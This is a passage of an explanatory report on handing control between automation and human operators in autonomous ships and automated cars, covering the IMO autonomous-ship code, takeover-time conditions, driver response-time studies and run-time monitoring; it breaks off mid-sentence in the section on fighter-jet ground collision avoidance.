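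Lloyd's Register, a classification society (which sets technical standards for ships and certifies them), addressed the envelope's ambiguities in 2025 research written in consultation with the University of Warwick. It proposed a refined envelope that supplements the operational design domain with system configurations, transitions between states, and the division of tasks between people and automation. Including transitions would address the waiting period, because the rules would then specify who has the task while control is being transferred.

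The terms also cause trouble. Rødseth and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines for approving autonomous ships and found the same words used in different ways. The American Bureau of Shipping requires an "operational envelope" that can include the ship's geographic area, whereas Rødseth and colleagues deliberately leave the area out. They do include "geographic or fairway conditions", by which they seem to mean the kind of water, such as a narrow channel, rather than its location. Two engineers could therefore agree that a ship is within its envelope but mean different things. The Japanese society ClassNK uses another term, "operational design domain", for something close to Rødseth and colleagues' envelope.

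Lloyd's Register has changed its position on this question. Its 2017 code for unmanned vessels was the only one of the six that did not mention how people and automation divide responsibility. The University of Warwick (2024) reported that people working on safety had widely adopted the operational design domain and acknowledged the need for further concepts such as the envelope.

### Moving an approved ship to a new route

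Rødseth and colleagues leave out the geographic area so that an owner can move a ship without repeating its whole approval. Five of the six sets of guidelines required the approval documents to include the area. Norway's, for example, required the owner to update those documents if the area changed.

They instead describe a voyage by its conditions. They break a ship's trip between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway into 10 legs and port operations, or 20 with the return journey. Many of these are similar, so they group them into six use cases, such as transit in sheltered water. Each use case covers a range of values for variables like traffic density and the depth of water under the keel. For three example functions (energy production, cargo handling and navigation), eight mappings are enough to assign the work in all six cases.

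A new route then has to pass a subset test. Let U_1i be the approved use cases, whose union is O_1, and let U_2j be the use cases of the new route, whose union is O_2. If every new use case lies inside some approved one, the new state space lies inside the old one:

for every j there is an i such that U_2j ⊆ U_1i, and therefore O_2 ⊆ O_1

Suppose the authorities have approved sheltered transit with waves up to two metres, visibility of at least half a mile and at most 20 ships nearby. That approval covers a fjord with waves up to 1.5 metres, visibility of at least a mile and at most 12 ships nearby. It doesn't cover a fjord with waves up to 2.5 metres, so the owner needs a new approval for the rougher conditions.

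The test can reject a route that is covered. If one approved use case has 0 to 5 ships and another has 6 to 20, a new leg with 3 to 8 ships fits inside neither, although together they cover it. The owner can fix this by splitting the new leg into one with 3 to 5 ships and one with 6 to 8.

Wrongly accepting a route is the more serious error. If the list of variables omits drifting ice and the approval follows Shakeri's permissive assumption, a route through an ice field passes the test. Before a ship moves to a new area, someone therefore has to check for conditions that the old area did not have.

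The list of variables may also omit the operator. A shore centre that supervised one ship on the old route might supervise three on the new one, and its staff might take longer to respond. The ship could then be less safe even if the waves and traffic were identical. An owner who relies on the subset test should therefore include staffing among the conditions or check it separately.

### When the operator depends on a radio link

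*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated driving system cannot safely take over because it was not designed to work there.

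Companies often deal with this by choosing roads with good network coverage. Brettin and colleagues object that no manufacturer can guarantee the connection, since it depends on phone masts and how many other people are using them. Braking in a straight line isn't a general solution either. In an earlier study, several members of the same team simulated a remotely driven car that braked this way on an urban road with another vehicle behind it, and judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions.

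They would instead let a remote operator drive or assist the car only where the car can, without the connection, carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimum risk condition. In their example, the automated driving system and the remote operator can both handle a dry motorway at 80 km/h. In rain, the automated driving system may not drive, but the remote operator may, because a dedicated system on board can still bring the car to a safe stop. Neither may drive in snow. An authority might therefore permit the car on that motorway in summer but not in winter.

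This adds a requirement that the ship envelope lacks. Rødseth and colleagues describe a fallback space, but their equations don't require that the ship can reach it from every state in the envelope. A ship in a narrow channel with a failed thruster could have an operator assigned to every task and still have nowhere to stop safely. Under the rule for cars, the designer would have to exclude that state or give the ship a way to reach a minimum risk condition from it.

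The drawback is that remote operation can no longer extend the car's domain without limit. Brettin and colleagues concede that a system that can always reach a minimum risk condition by itself is in effect a Level 4 system, and manufacturers often turn to remote operators to avoid the difficulty of building one. They answer that stopping safely is a smaller task than completing the trip. This is plausible for rain on a motorway, but less so for a construction site, where the car still has to recognise workers and barriers before it can choose a place to stop.

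In the snow example, it snows unexpectedly in summer and the automated driving system can still carry out the manoeuvre as the snow begins. This holds only if it was not already raining. If it was, that system was already outside its own domain, so the system that covers rain has to carry out the manoeuvre.

The proposal is a design argument that nobody has yet tested on a road. One of its authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars, although the rule would restrict what such companies can offer. A German regulation of July 2025 on remotely driven vehicles already requires a defined operating domain and a function for minimal risk manoeuvres. It does not specify in detail how that function must work, which is the question Brettin and colleagues are trying to settle.

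### The international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), and IMO has invited governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable.

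IMO's safety committee agreed on "operational envelope" as a working term in June 2023, according to IACS (2026), the international association of classification societies. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* keeps both this term and "operational design domain". In the Code, an operational design domain applies to a single system or function, such as collision avoidance, and includes internal events such as the failure of a component. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which includes the domains of all its relevant systems.

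This arrangement lets the code distinguish several situations:

- In normal operation, the ship is within its envelope.
- In a degraded state, one system has left its design domain, but the ship as a whole can continue within its envelope.
- In a fallback state, the ship can no longer stay within its envelope and has entered a state that its designers defined beforehand.
- In an unsafe state, the ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state.

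For example, if a camera fails but the radar and the shore operator can compensate, the ship is in a degraded state. If the connection to shore then fails as well, the ship may have to enter a fallback state, such as holding its position.

The envelope must include the division of tasks between people and systems, which the car definition lacks. A summary of that division also accompanies the ship's safety certificate. Each autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to use the run-time monitor to detect whether its present state is within its design domain.

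The code is less exact about gaps and conflicts. Its envelope should show the conditions in which the ship can operate safely, "including all reasonably foreseeable degraded states", which nearly requires complete coverage. But the provisions on the envelope include no condition like the pairwise one. A designer could submit the faulty rules from the worked example, and the conflict at five ships could be caught only in the risk assessment or by an alert official.

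IMO also lists the geographic area among the envelope's contents, contrary to Rødseth and colleagues' proposal. If the owner changes the ship's concept of operations, the document the approval is based on, the affected part of the risk assessment has to be repeated. The government concerned may decide how much work that involves, so an owner could still use the subset test to argue that a new route needs little work. In the code's example of a change, remote operators approved to control one ship are given a second, and the approval's assumptions may need another review.

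### Autonomy and human oversight

One of the code's stated objectives is to require human oversight and control. It also defines processes or equipment as autonomous if they are designed and verified to determine control actions "without human intervention" under specified conditions. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that these provisions seem contradictory and doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice under the code. She worked from an advanced draft because the final text was not yet public, and wrote that the draft mentioned the contradiction without elaborating on it.

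The adopted definitions weaken her objection. IMO defines an agent as a person or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions", which separates the two roles. Software can decide to turn the ship while a person supervises without intervening. The code also defines "override" as taking over functions under autonomous or remote operation, which implies that people have some power over autonomous functions.

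Her practical question remains. If oversight means someone must watch the screen throughout, the function may count as autonomous under the code but not under Rødseth and Wennersberg's stricter definition, which requires that the operator be able to leave it unattended. If oversight means only that someone must be available, the rules have to specify how quickly that person can respond. An owner planning for one operator to supervise several ships needs to know which the government will require.

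IMO (2026) emphasises that the master always keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when not on board. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, a commentary from the classification society DNV, Kasimatis adds that the master must be able to intervene when needed. The questions he lists as still open include human oversight, fallback arrangements, and the division of responsibility between the ship, the master and the shore centre.

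IMO plans to use experience with the voluntary code to settle such questions. Its safety committee is due to consider the framework for collecting that experience in December 2026. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments and the classification societies they authorise will keep assessing each project individually, so two ships with the same rules for passing control could be judged differently under different flags.

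## How much time the human needs and how much the machine must give

A rule that gives a task to the operator is safe only if the operator can take over in time. The inequality that Rødseth and colleagues propose compares the operator's response time, T_MR, with the machine's response deadline, T_DL. The operator may leave the controls only if

T_DL > T_MR

Both times are worst cases. It is not enough that a typical operator would usually get back in time.

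### Deadlines the machine can and cannot calculate

Rødseth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation that can run for a while without a person. Under "partial" automation, the machine cannot calculate how long it can keep control. A plain autopilot, for example, holds its course until something gets in the way, but it cannot predict when that will happen. The operator has to judge how long it is safe to be away, and so stays near the controls.

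Under "constrained" automation, the machine can calculate its deadline and alert the operator at least T_DL before someone has to take over. A battery-powered ferry could do this for its energy supply by comparing the remaining charge with its consumption. The operator can go further away because the machine will alert them in time.

The inequality may well hold under partial automation too, but neither party can check it.

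### The shortest deadline

A ship performs several functions at once, and each can have its own deadline. Rødseth and colleagues take the smallest as the deadline of the whole ship:

T_DL = min (T_DL,1, T_DL,2, …, T_DL,n)

They also estimate that an operator who is awake but busy elsewhere needs about one minute, and one who is asleep needs about 20 minutes. The table combines these estimates with invented deadlines for three functions.

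| | Open water | Near a busy port |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding other ships | 30 min | 6 min |
| Keeping to the planned track | 45 min | 15 min |
| Supplying energy | 120 min | 120 min |
| **Whole ship (T_DL)** | **30 min** | **6 min** |
| Operator awake elsewhere (T_MR = 1 min) | Condition holds | Condition holds |
| Operator asleep (T_MR = 20 min) | Condition holds | Condition fails |

Near the port, a sleeping operator would arrive 14 minutes too late. Collision avoidance sets the limit, so a bigger fuel reserve would not help. The owner has to improve collision avoidance or keep the operator awake.

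The minimum is correct only if each deadline allows for failures in the other functions. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, describes how the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power off Norway in March 2019, relying partly on the investigators' interim report. The ship was close to shore in a storm when a generator raised an alarm for low oil pressure at 13:37. Generators began shutting down at 13:45, and by 13:58 the ship had no power or propulsion. Porathe presumes that the designers wanted to protect the engines and gave the crew no chance to postpone the shutdown. Without power, the crew could not steer away from the rocks, however good their navigation equipment was. The ship drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restarted the generators.

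One operator may also have to take over two functions at once. If the collision alarm and an engine alarm sound together, the operator needs longer to understand the situation than if only one had sounded, so a T_MR measured with single alarms would be too short.

### When the fallback takes time

If the operator does not arrive, the ship has to reach a minimum risk condition, such as holding its position, and getting there takes time. Let T_F be the time this manoeuvre needs. Suppose the machine issues a request to intervene at time zero and the ship stops being safe at T_DL. The machine must then begin the manoeuvre no later than T_DL − T_F. To take over before it begins, the operator must be ready by that moment:

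T_MR < T_DL − T_F

or, rearranged,

T_DL > T_MR + T_F

Suppose the ship in the table needs 12 minutes to slow down and hold its position in open water. The machine has to start this manoeuvre at the 18-minute mark, but the sleeping operator needs 20 minutes to take over. The simple condition holds (30 > 20), but the stricter one fails (30 < 20 + 12). Near the port the ship is already moving slowly, so the manoeuvre might take only four minutes. An operator who is awake still meets the stricter condition there, since 6 > 1 + 4.

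The operator's own manoeuvre takes time as well. If steering clear takes T_H after the operator is ready, the condition becomes:

T_DL > T_MR + max(T_F, T_H)

Only the larger of the two counts, because either the machine or the operator carries out a manoeuvre, not both in succession.

A ship that fails the stricter condition can still keep itself safe by stopping before the operator arrives, if its fallback works and T_DL exceeds T_F. But it will sometimes stop when a prompt operator could have kept it moving, and a stopped ship in a busy channel is a hazard to others.

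In Rødseth and colleagues' example, the system activates the minimum risk condition when T_DL expires. This is safe only if T_DL ends at the last moment when the fallback can still start. If a designer instead measures T_DL to the moment of danger, the fallback starts too late. Teams working on the same ship therefore need to agree on when T_DL ends.

### How long drivers take

Most measurements of human response times come from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's intervention by braking, steering or pressing a button. The studies yielded 520 mean times, one for each group and condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

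Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which shows more directly what each change does.

| Change | Average effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (five or fewer studies) | +1.19 s |
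| Audible request instead of a purely visual one (five or fewer studies) | −1.41 s |

As the first row shows, drivers who get a longer warning take longer to respond, which complicates measuring T_MR. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, shows the same pattern. With three, four, six and seven seconds available, drivers took on average 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. The longest average in the meta-analysis came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown.

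Drivers given a long warning could probably respond faster but see no reason to. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. Until that research is done, designers should not apply response times measured with one length of warning to another. A longer warning also adds less spare time than it seems to, because drivers use up part of the extra time before responding.

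Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long 26 people in a simulated car needed to take over when they were in no hurry. The drivers read a newspaper or monitored the system until prompted to take over. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, the prompts came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds in normal motorway driving. Drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Those with a newspaper took longer, and their times varied more. The researchers warned against using data from emergencies to set the warning time for ordinary handovers.

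In an ordinary handover, such as at a planned motorway exit, the car can calculate when it will reach the exit, so it can easily give the driver half a minute's notice. An obstacle in the lane may leave only a few seconds.

### Touching the controls and regaining control

A driver may grab the wheel before understanding why the car issued the takeover request. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that researchers measure "takeover time" to two different endpoints. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel or press a button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, commonly turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

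Drivers can take much longer to regain control of a car than to signal that they are taking over. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports both times for 540 simulated takeovers. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average, and at most 5.55, to press a button to take over. They then needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control, and 21.20 in the slowest case. A designer who measured only the button press would wrongly conclude that six seconds was enough for everyone.

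A driver who makes a deliberate input may still not be coping. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. It also cites researchers who found that drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car in some situations, and who recommended that the car stop by itself without issuing a takeover request. Li, Xuan and Li (2023), in *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, add a recovery phase after the reaction and control phases. They tested 40 drivers in a simulator with warnings of three and five seconds, in light and heavy traffic, and recorded each phase separately.

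T_MR as Rødseth and colleagues define it includes understanding the situation, so it ends when the operator is ready to act, not when the hands touch the wheel. The time needed to steer clear and steady the car belongs to T_H. A designer who takes T_MR from one study and T_H from another has to check that the first measurement ends when the second begins, or part of the process will be missing.

### Why an average cannot serve as T_MR

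Takeover times are skewed, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, so if a designer allowed only 3.89 seconds for the control phase, the average in the visibility experiment, more than a third of drivers would run out of time.

The calculation uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve. Zhang and colleagues found that this shape fitted their averages better than a normal curve did. The mean of 3.89 seconds and the standard deviation of 2.81 determine its two parameters:

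σ² = ln(1 + (2.81 / 3.89)²) ≈ 0.42, so σ ≈ 0.65

μ = ln(3.89) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.15

The time that covers a given share of takeovers is then e^(μ + zσ), where z is the standard normal quantile for that share.

| Share of takeovers covered | z | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3.2 s |
| 63% | 0.32 | 3.9 s (the mean) |
| 95% | 1.64 | 9.2 s |
| 99% | 2.33 | 14.2 s |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 23.4 s |

The log-normal curve is an assumption, but it predicts that the slowest of 540 takeovers would last about 21 seconds, close to the 21.20 seconds the researchers recorded. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would predict about 12 seconds.

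If a car requests one takeover a day, covering 99% of them still leaves the driver without enough time three or four times a year. These figures also exclude the roughly three seconds before the driver presses the button.

The meta-analysis also doesn't show how individual drivers differ, because all 520 of its values are averages or estimates of averages. In their slides on the same work, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) note that individual drivers could have taken much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Zhang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. Whatever slows the average driver therefore tends to make response times vary more, so a fixed margin added to the average covers fewer drivers in harder conditions. Stanton accordingly advised designers to accommodate "the full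 range of response times", according to The Engineer.

T_MR cannot be long enough for every driver. Some drivers may be slower than anyone tested in an experiment, and a driver who has fainted will never respond. The designer therefore has to set T_MR at a high percentile of response times and provide a fallback for everyone slower. The choice of percentile depends on how bad the fallback is. A designer might accept using the fallback once in a hundred requests if the car can pull onto a wide shoulder, but not if it would stop in a live lane.

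### How much margin to add

In their review, Liang and colleagues propose giving each driver their predicted takeover time plus a buffer. Warnings recommended in the literature ranged from five to 15 seconds. Subtracting measured takeover times from these left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Mercedes-Benz gave its drivers 10 seconds in total, and UN Regulation 157, the international rule for such cars, also includes a warning period.

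Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested how the buffer affects driving. Their 57 participants sat in a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h towards a crash scene in its lane. The car requested a takeover seven seconds, or about 194 metres, before the crash scene. Each participant did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in a memory task. Everyone avoided a crash, but in denser traffic drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe.

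Drivers performed best when they had five or six seconds left after taking over, but the experiment does not show that having this much time left caused the better driving. Every driver had the same seven seconds of warning, so those with six seconds left were the ones who had responded in one. Quick drivers may also be more skilled, and a slow driver might perform worse even with six seconds left. Testing this would require giving warnings of different lengths to drivers who respond about equally fast.

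The participants also said how much more or less time they would have liked, and the researchers turned their answers into a rule. If the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, the car adds 6.35 seconds to it; otherwise it adds 5.30. The rule has a flaw at the boundary, because a driver predicted to need 3.0 seconds gets 9.35, while one predicted to need 3.1 gets only 8.40. The rule's average error in matching the participants' preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds. But the researchers had derived the rule from the same people's answers, and nobody has yet driven a car that uses it.

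Warning drivers too early can also cause trouble, because they may take the request for a false alarm if nothing appears to be wrong. The review cites a study in which seven seconds of warning was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Some people are more comfortable with longer warnings, though, and older participants in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. A machine with a distant deadline can therefore wait before issuing its request, as long as it leaves enough time for T_MR and the manoeuvre that follows.

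### What simulators cannot show

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators let researchers repeat dangerous events safely, but participants know that they cannot be hurt and that a request is coming. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, and participants had practised for 10 minutes. A real driver might get the first request after months of uneventful trips, when their skills may have faded from lack of practice.

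The second takeover in an experiment is on average one second faster than the first, so averages over nine takeovers probably overstate how quickly people would take over on the road. Fear of a real crash could make drivers faster, or lead them to brake or swerve too hard. Simulator studies cannot show which effect is larger.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between simple and sophisticated simulators, which is mildly reassuring, though they mostly compared simulators with one another. In their review, Liang and colleagues note that times from real cars can differ substantially. They cite 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles, which took about 1.14 seconds on average. That is much faster than the simulator average, but it doesn't show that ordinary owners would respond as quickly after reading a newspaper for an hour.

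Sleep is even harder to study on the road. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, some participants could sleep in the reclined seat of a simulated car. The car then raised the backrest, gave them 30 seconds to take over, and stopped if they had not. That is far less than the 20 minutes Rødseth and colleagues allow for a sleeping ship's officer, partly because the driver wakes up already at the controls.

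### Ships' masters

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, looked for evidence on conventional ships. They reasoned that from the master's point of view, a ship under a junior officer's command already runs autonomously until the officer calls for help. They surveyed 47 master mariners about such calls.

| | Average | Longest answer |
|---|---|---|
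| Time to reach the bridge and understand, in an emergency | 2.9 min | 10 min |
| The same in a routine call | 6.1 min | 30 min |

These answers suggest that one minute is too short for an operator who has to walk to the bridge. In their most stressful calls, masters needed 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 minutes available, an average margin of five minutes. But someone who needs 10 minutes would have arrived too late for the average emergency. T_DL must exceed T_MR on every occasion, so comparing their averages is not enough, as was also true of the driver data.

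Experience made almost no difference to the times that masters reported. How they received the information seems to have mattered more. In the 37 most stressful cases, masters rated the officer's handover effective 27 times and the bridge alarms effective 18 times. On a ship without a watch officer, the operator may at first have only the alarm, so the response could take longer than the masters reported.

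Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and the answers come from memory. A master recalling a frightening night years ago is unlikely to know whether something took three minutes or five. The survey is still a useful check on designers' assumptions, and timed drills on real ships would be a fairly cheap way to improve on it.

### Operators who watch several vehicles

A remote operator doesn't have to walk to the bridge but may be busy with another ship. Porathe says that whether the operator needs "six seconds or six minutes" depends on how complex the situation is and how closely the operator has been following it. An operator who has been working on another ship is likely to need minutes.

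Under an earlier project, MUNIN, one operator would monitor six ships on the open ocean and probably only one during mooring. Porathe proposes giving the machine "operator readiness levels" that indicate how long the operator may take to respond at any time, so that it can time its request accordingly. The operator's screen would count down the time left before the ship acts by itself.

The number of ships changes T_MR even if the operator works at the same speed. Suppose each of six ships requests help at random, on average once every 10 hours, and each request takes 20 minutes to handle. For any one ship, the other five each occupy the operator for one-thirtieth of the time, so about one request in six will arrive while the operator is busy. That ship may wait up to 20 minutes, or sometimes longer, before anyone looks at its alarm. If fog covers all six ships, they may all request help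 at once, and the last in line could wait well over an hour.

An owner can respond by adding staff, keeping ships in different waters or ranking requests by deadline. Otherwise, T_MR has to include the wait.

Porathe's paper proposes a design and reports no response times. Studies of remote driving do not fill this gap. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, used data from public roads in Las Vegas and found that remote drivers' control of the car improved over roughly the first 600 kilometres. But each driver was driving only one car, so the results do not show how quickly people can switch to a vehicle they were not watching.

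### Deadlines that other people set

The time the machine can give is hardest to calculate when it depends on what other people do. A ferry's automation can calculate when the battery will run down, but a fishing boat may turn across the ferry's bow at any moment. Constrained automation still needs a calculated deadline for every function, including collision avoidance.

The machine can calculate a lower limit without predicting anyone's intentions, by assuming the worst that physics allows. Suppose an autonomous ship moves at 12 knots, other vessels in the area can do at most 24, and the ship can reliably detect them at 12 nautical miles. The fastest possible approach is 36 knots, or 0.6 miles a minute, so no undetected vessel can reach the ship in less than 20 minutes:

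T_DL ≥ 12 / 0.6 = 20 minutes

If the fallback takes 12 minutes, the operator has eight minutes. That is enough for the average master in an emergency but not for the slowest in the survey, let alone someone asleep. The 30-minute deadline in the earlier table would require detection at 18 miles, which may be impossible for a small wooden boat.

This method fails in busy water. A vessel half a mile away could arrive in 50 seconds, although it will almost certainly pass safely. If the machine's deadlines were always based on the worst case, it would issue requests constantly, and the operator might as well stay at the controls. Basing them on other vessels following the collision regulations gives the operator more time, but that time is no longer guaranteed. Porathe points out that the regulations use phrases such as "in ample time", so even two crews that follow them may act at different moments.

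Cars have less room for either method. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations they could not handle. The cars requested a takeover only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane, which is too late for almost any driver. These requests were late because the cars did not predict their own limits, not because of another road user's actions. In their experiment paper, Liang and colleagues accept that a sudden cut-in by another vehicle leaves little room to design a sufficient warning, and say the car should request a takeover or take evasive action at once.

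Rødseth and colleagues suggest that new regulations or information exchange between ships could make collision avoidance easier to automate. Porathe mentions separated traffic lanes and ships that share their planned routes. If a nearby ship has transmitted its route for the next half hour, the machine can calculate a useful deadline from it. The other crew may still change its route, so the machine has to keep checking the ship's actual course and recalculate the deadline as soon as the ship departs from the plan.

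## How the machine checks the conditions during operation

The machine needs a run-time monitor to detect that fog is thickening or that a nearby ship has left its planned route. The monitor checks during operation whether the stated conditions hold and triggers a change of mode if they do not.

Shakeri defines the check for cars. The sensors measure attributes such as road type and speed at the present time and place, and the resulting combination of values is the "current operational domain", or COD. The car is inside its operational design domain exactly when the written specification is true of those values:

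COD ∈ ODD ⟺ the specification is true of COD

On the imaginary ship from the worked example, the machine may avoid other ships only if visibility is at least two nautical miles. A monitor for that rule works in four steps:

1. A sensor measures a signal. Here it gives one visibility reading a minute.
2. The monitor applies a rule to the readings. The rule has a threshold (two miles) and often a duration (three readings in a row).
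3. The monitor produces a verdict. The rule holds, or it is broken, or there are too few readings to tell.
4. The verdict triggers a change of mode. If the rule is broken, the ship issues a request to intervene, and the machine keeps control until the operator takes over or the fallback begins.

### Rules with durations

Engineers often write rules such as "at least two miles for three readings in a row" in signal temporal logic, a notation that Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004 for statements about measured quantities over time. For example:

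□[0,2] (v ≥ 2)

Here v is the visibility in nautical miles, the square means "always", and the brackets give the period in minutes. The formula means that visibility is at least two nautical miles throughout the next two minutes. A diamond in place of the square would mean "at some time in that period".

True or false is a crude verdict, because visibility of 2.1 miles satisfies the rule just as well as visibility of 10. The formula's robustness value shows how far the system is from breaking the rule. For an "always" formula, it is the smallest margin in the period:

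ρ = min (v(t) − 2), for t from 0 to 2

Readings of 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4 miles give margins of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, so ρ = +0.1 and the rule holds. Readings of 2.2, 1.8 and 2.1 give ρ = −0.2, so the rule is broken. The size of ρ also shows how large the sensor error can be before the result may be wrong. If the sensor may overstate visibility by 0.2 miles, a ρ of +0.1 does not prove that visibility was above two miles.

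Robustness values are hard to compare across different quantities. If a second rule limits traffic and has a margin of three ships, we can't tell whether that is smaller than a margin of 0.1 miles until both are on a common scale. The value also doesn't predict how soon the condition will fail. A ship with a margin of one mile may have an hour left in slowly thickening mist but only a minute if there is a fog bank ahead.

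The formula refers to the future, which the monitor has not yet measured. One reading below two miles shows that the rule is broken, but the monitor needs all three readings to confirm that it holds. Designers usually apply such a rule to the last two minutes instead, so the result describes the recent past.

### When the mode flickers

The table follows the ship for 11 minutes as visibility hovers around two miles. For simplicity, control changes as soon as the rule requires it. The columns compare three rules:

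- **One threshold:** the machine has control whenever the reading is at least 2.0 miles.
- **Two thresholds:** the operator takes over when the reading falls below 2.0, and the machine resumes only when it reaches 2.5.
- **Minimum time:** the operator takes over below 2.0, and the machine resumes after three readings in a row of at least 2.0.

| Minute | Reading (miles) | One threshold | Two thresholds | Minimum time |
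|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 1 | 2.1 | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 2 | 1.9 | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| 3 | 2.1 | Machine | Operator | Operator |
| 4 | 1.9 | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| 5 | 2.2 | Machine | Operator | Operator |
| 6 | 1.8 | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| 7 | 2.1 | Machine | Operator | Operator |
| 8 | 2.3 | Machine | Operator | Operator |
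| 9 | 2.4 | Machine | Operator | Machine |
| 10 | 2.6 | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 11 | 2.7 | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| **Changes of mode** | | **6** | **2** | **2** |

With one threshold, the operator gets three requests to intervene within five minutes, and control returns to the automation a minute after each. Either of the other rules prevents this repeated switching. Engineers use the term hysteresis for separate entry and exit thresholds, such as the limits of five and three ships in the earlier traffic example.

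The designer can calculate both thresholds. Suppose the machine can navigate safely down to 1.5 miles, the sensor may be wrong by 0.2 miles in either direction, fog can thicken by 0.1 miles a minute, and a handover takes up to three minutes. The exit threshold then has to be at least

1.5 + 0.2 + (3 × 0.1) = 2.0 miles

The entry threshold depends on the sensor's error. Two readings of the same visibility can differ by up to 0.4 miles, so a gap of 0.5 miles between the entry and exit thresholds ensures that sensor error alone can't make the system leave the mode and re-enter it.

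A minimum time gives a weaker guarantee. If the true visibility stays at 2.1 miles and each reading independently has an 80% chance of being 2.0 or more, the next three readings have a 51% chance (0.8³) of all passing. The machine may then resume control and lose it again a minute later.

Both fixes keep the operator at the controls for some time after conditions have improved. Also requiring three low readings before the ship calls anyone would prevent some false alarms, but it would delay the request by two minutes. Visibility could fall by another 0.2 miles in that time, so the exit threshold would have to rise to 2.2 miles.

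### The Simplex architecture

A monitor needs something safe to switch to. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complex controller runs the system in normal operation. A second controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and a switch gives it control if the complex one is about to take the system into a state from which the simple one could not recover it. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller has a backup based on the older and simpler control laws of the 747.

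Safety depends only on the simple controller and the switch, so the complex controller can contain errors or be a neural network that nobody can fully verify. The switch has to act before something goes wrong, while recovery is still possible.

Take a shuttle bus moving at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its simple controller does nothing but brake, at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is

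15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres

If the switch checks the distance only every 0.2 seconds, acting at 22.5 metres could be too late. Just after one check, the complex controller might accelerate the bus at 2 m/s². By the next check, the bus would have covered 3.0 metres and reached 15.4 m/s, and would need 23.7 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to act whenever the obstacle is less than about 26.8 metres away.

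The simple controller will fail if the brakes are weaker on ice or the sensors do not detect the obstacle, however carefully the engineers verified it. Handing control back also needs a rule like those in the visibility example, or the bus could switch repeatedly between braking and accelerating.

### When the machine takes control from the pilot

The F-16 fighter has a system with a similar structure, except that the complex controller is a human. Earlier collision warnings on fighters relied on the pilot to act. Whitcomb and colleagues (2011) argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that substantially reducing accidents further would require a system that also takes control, flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

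The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 G.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements, in order of priority:

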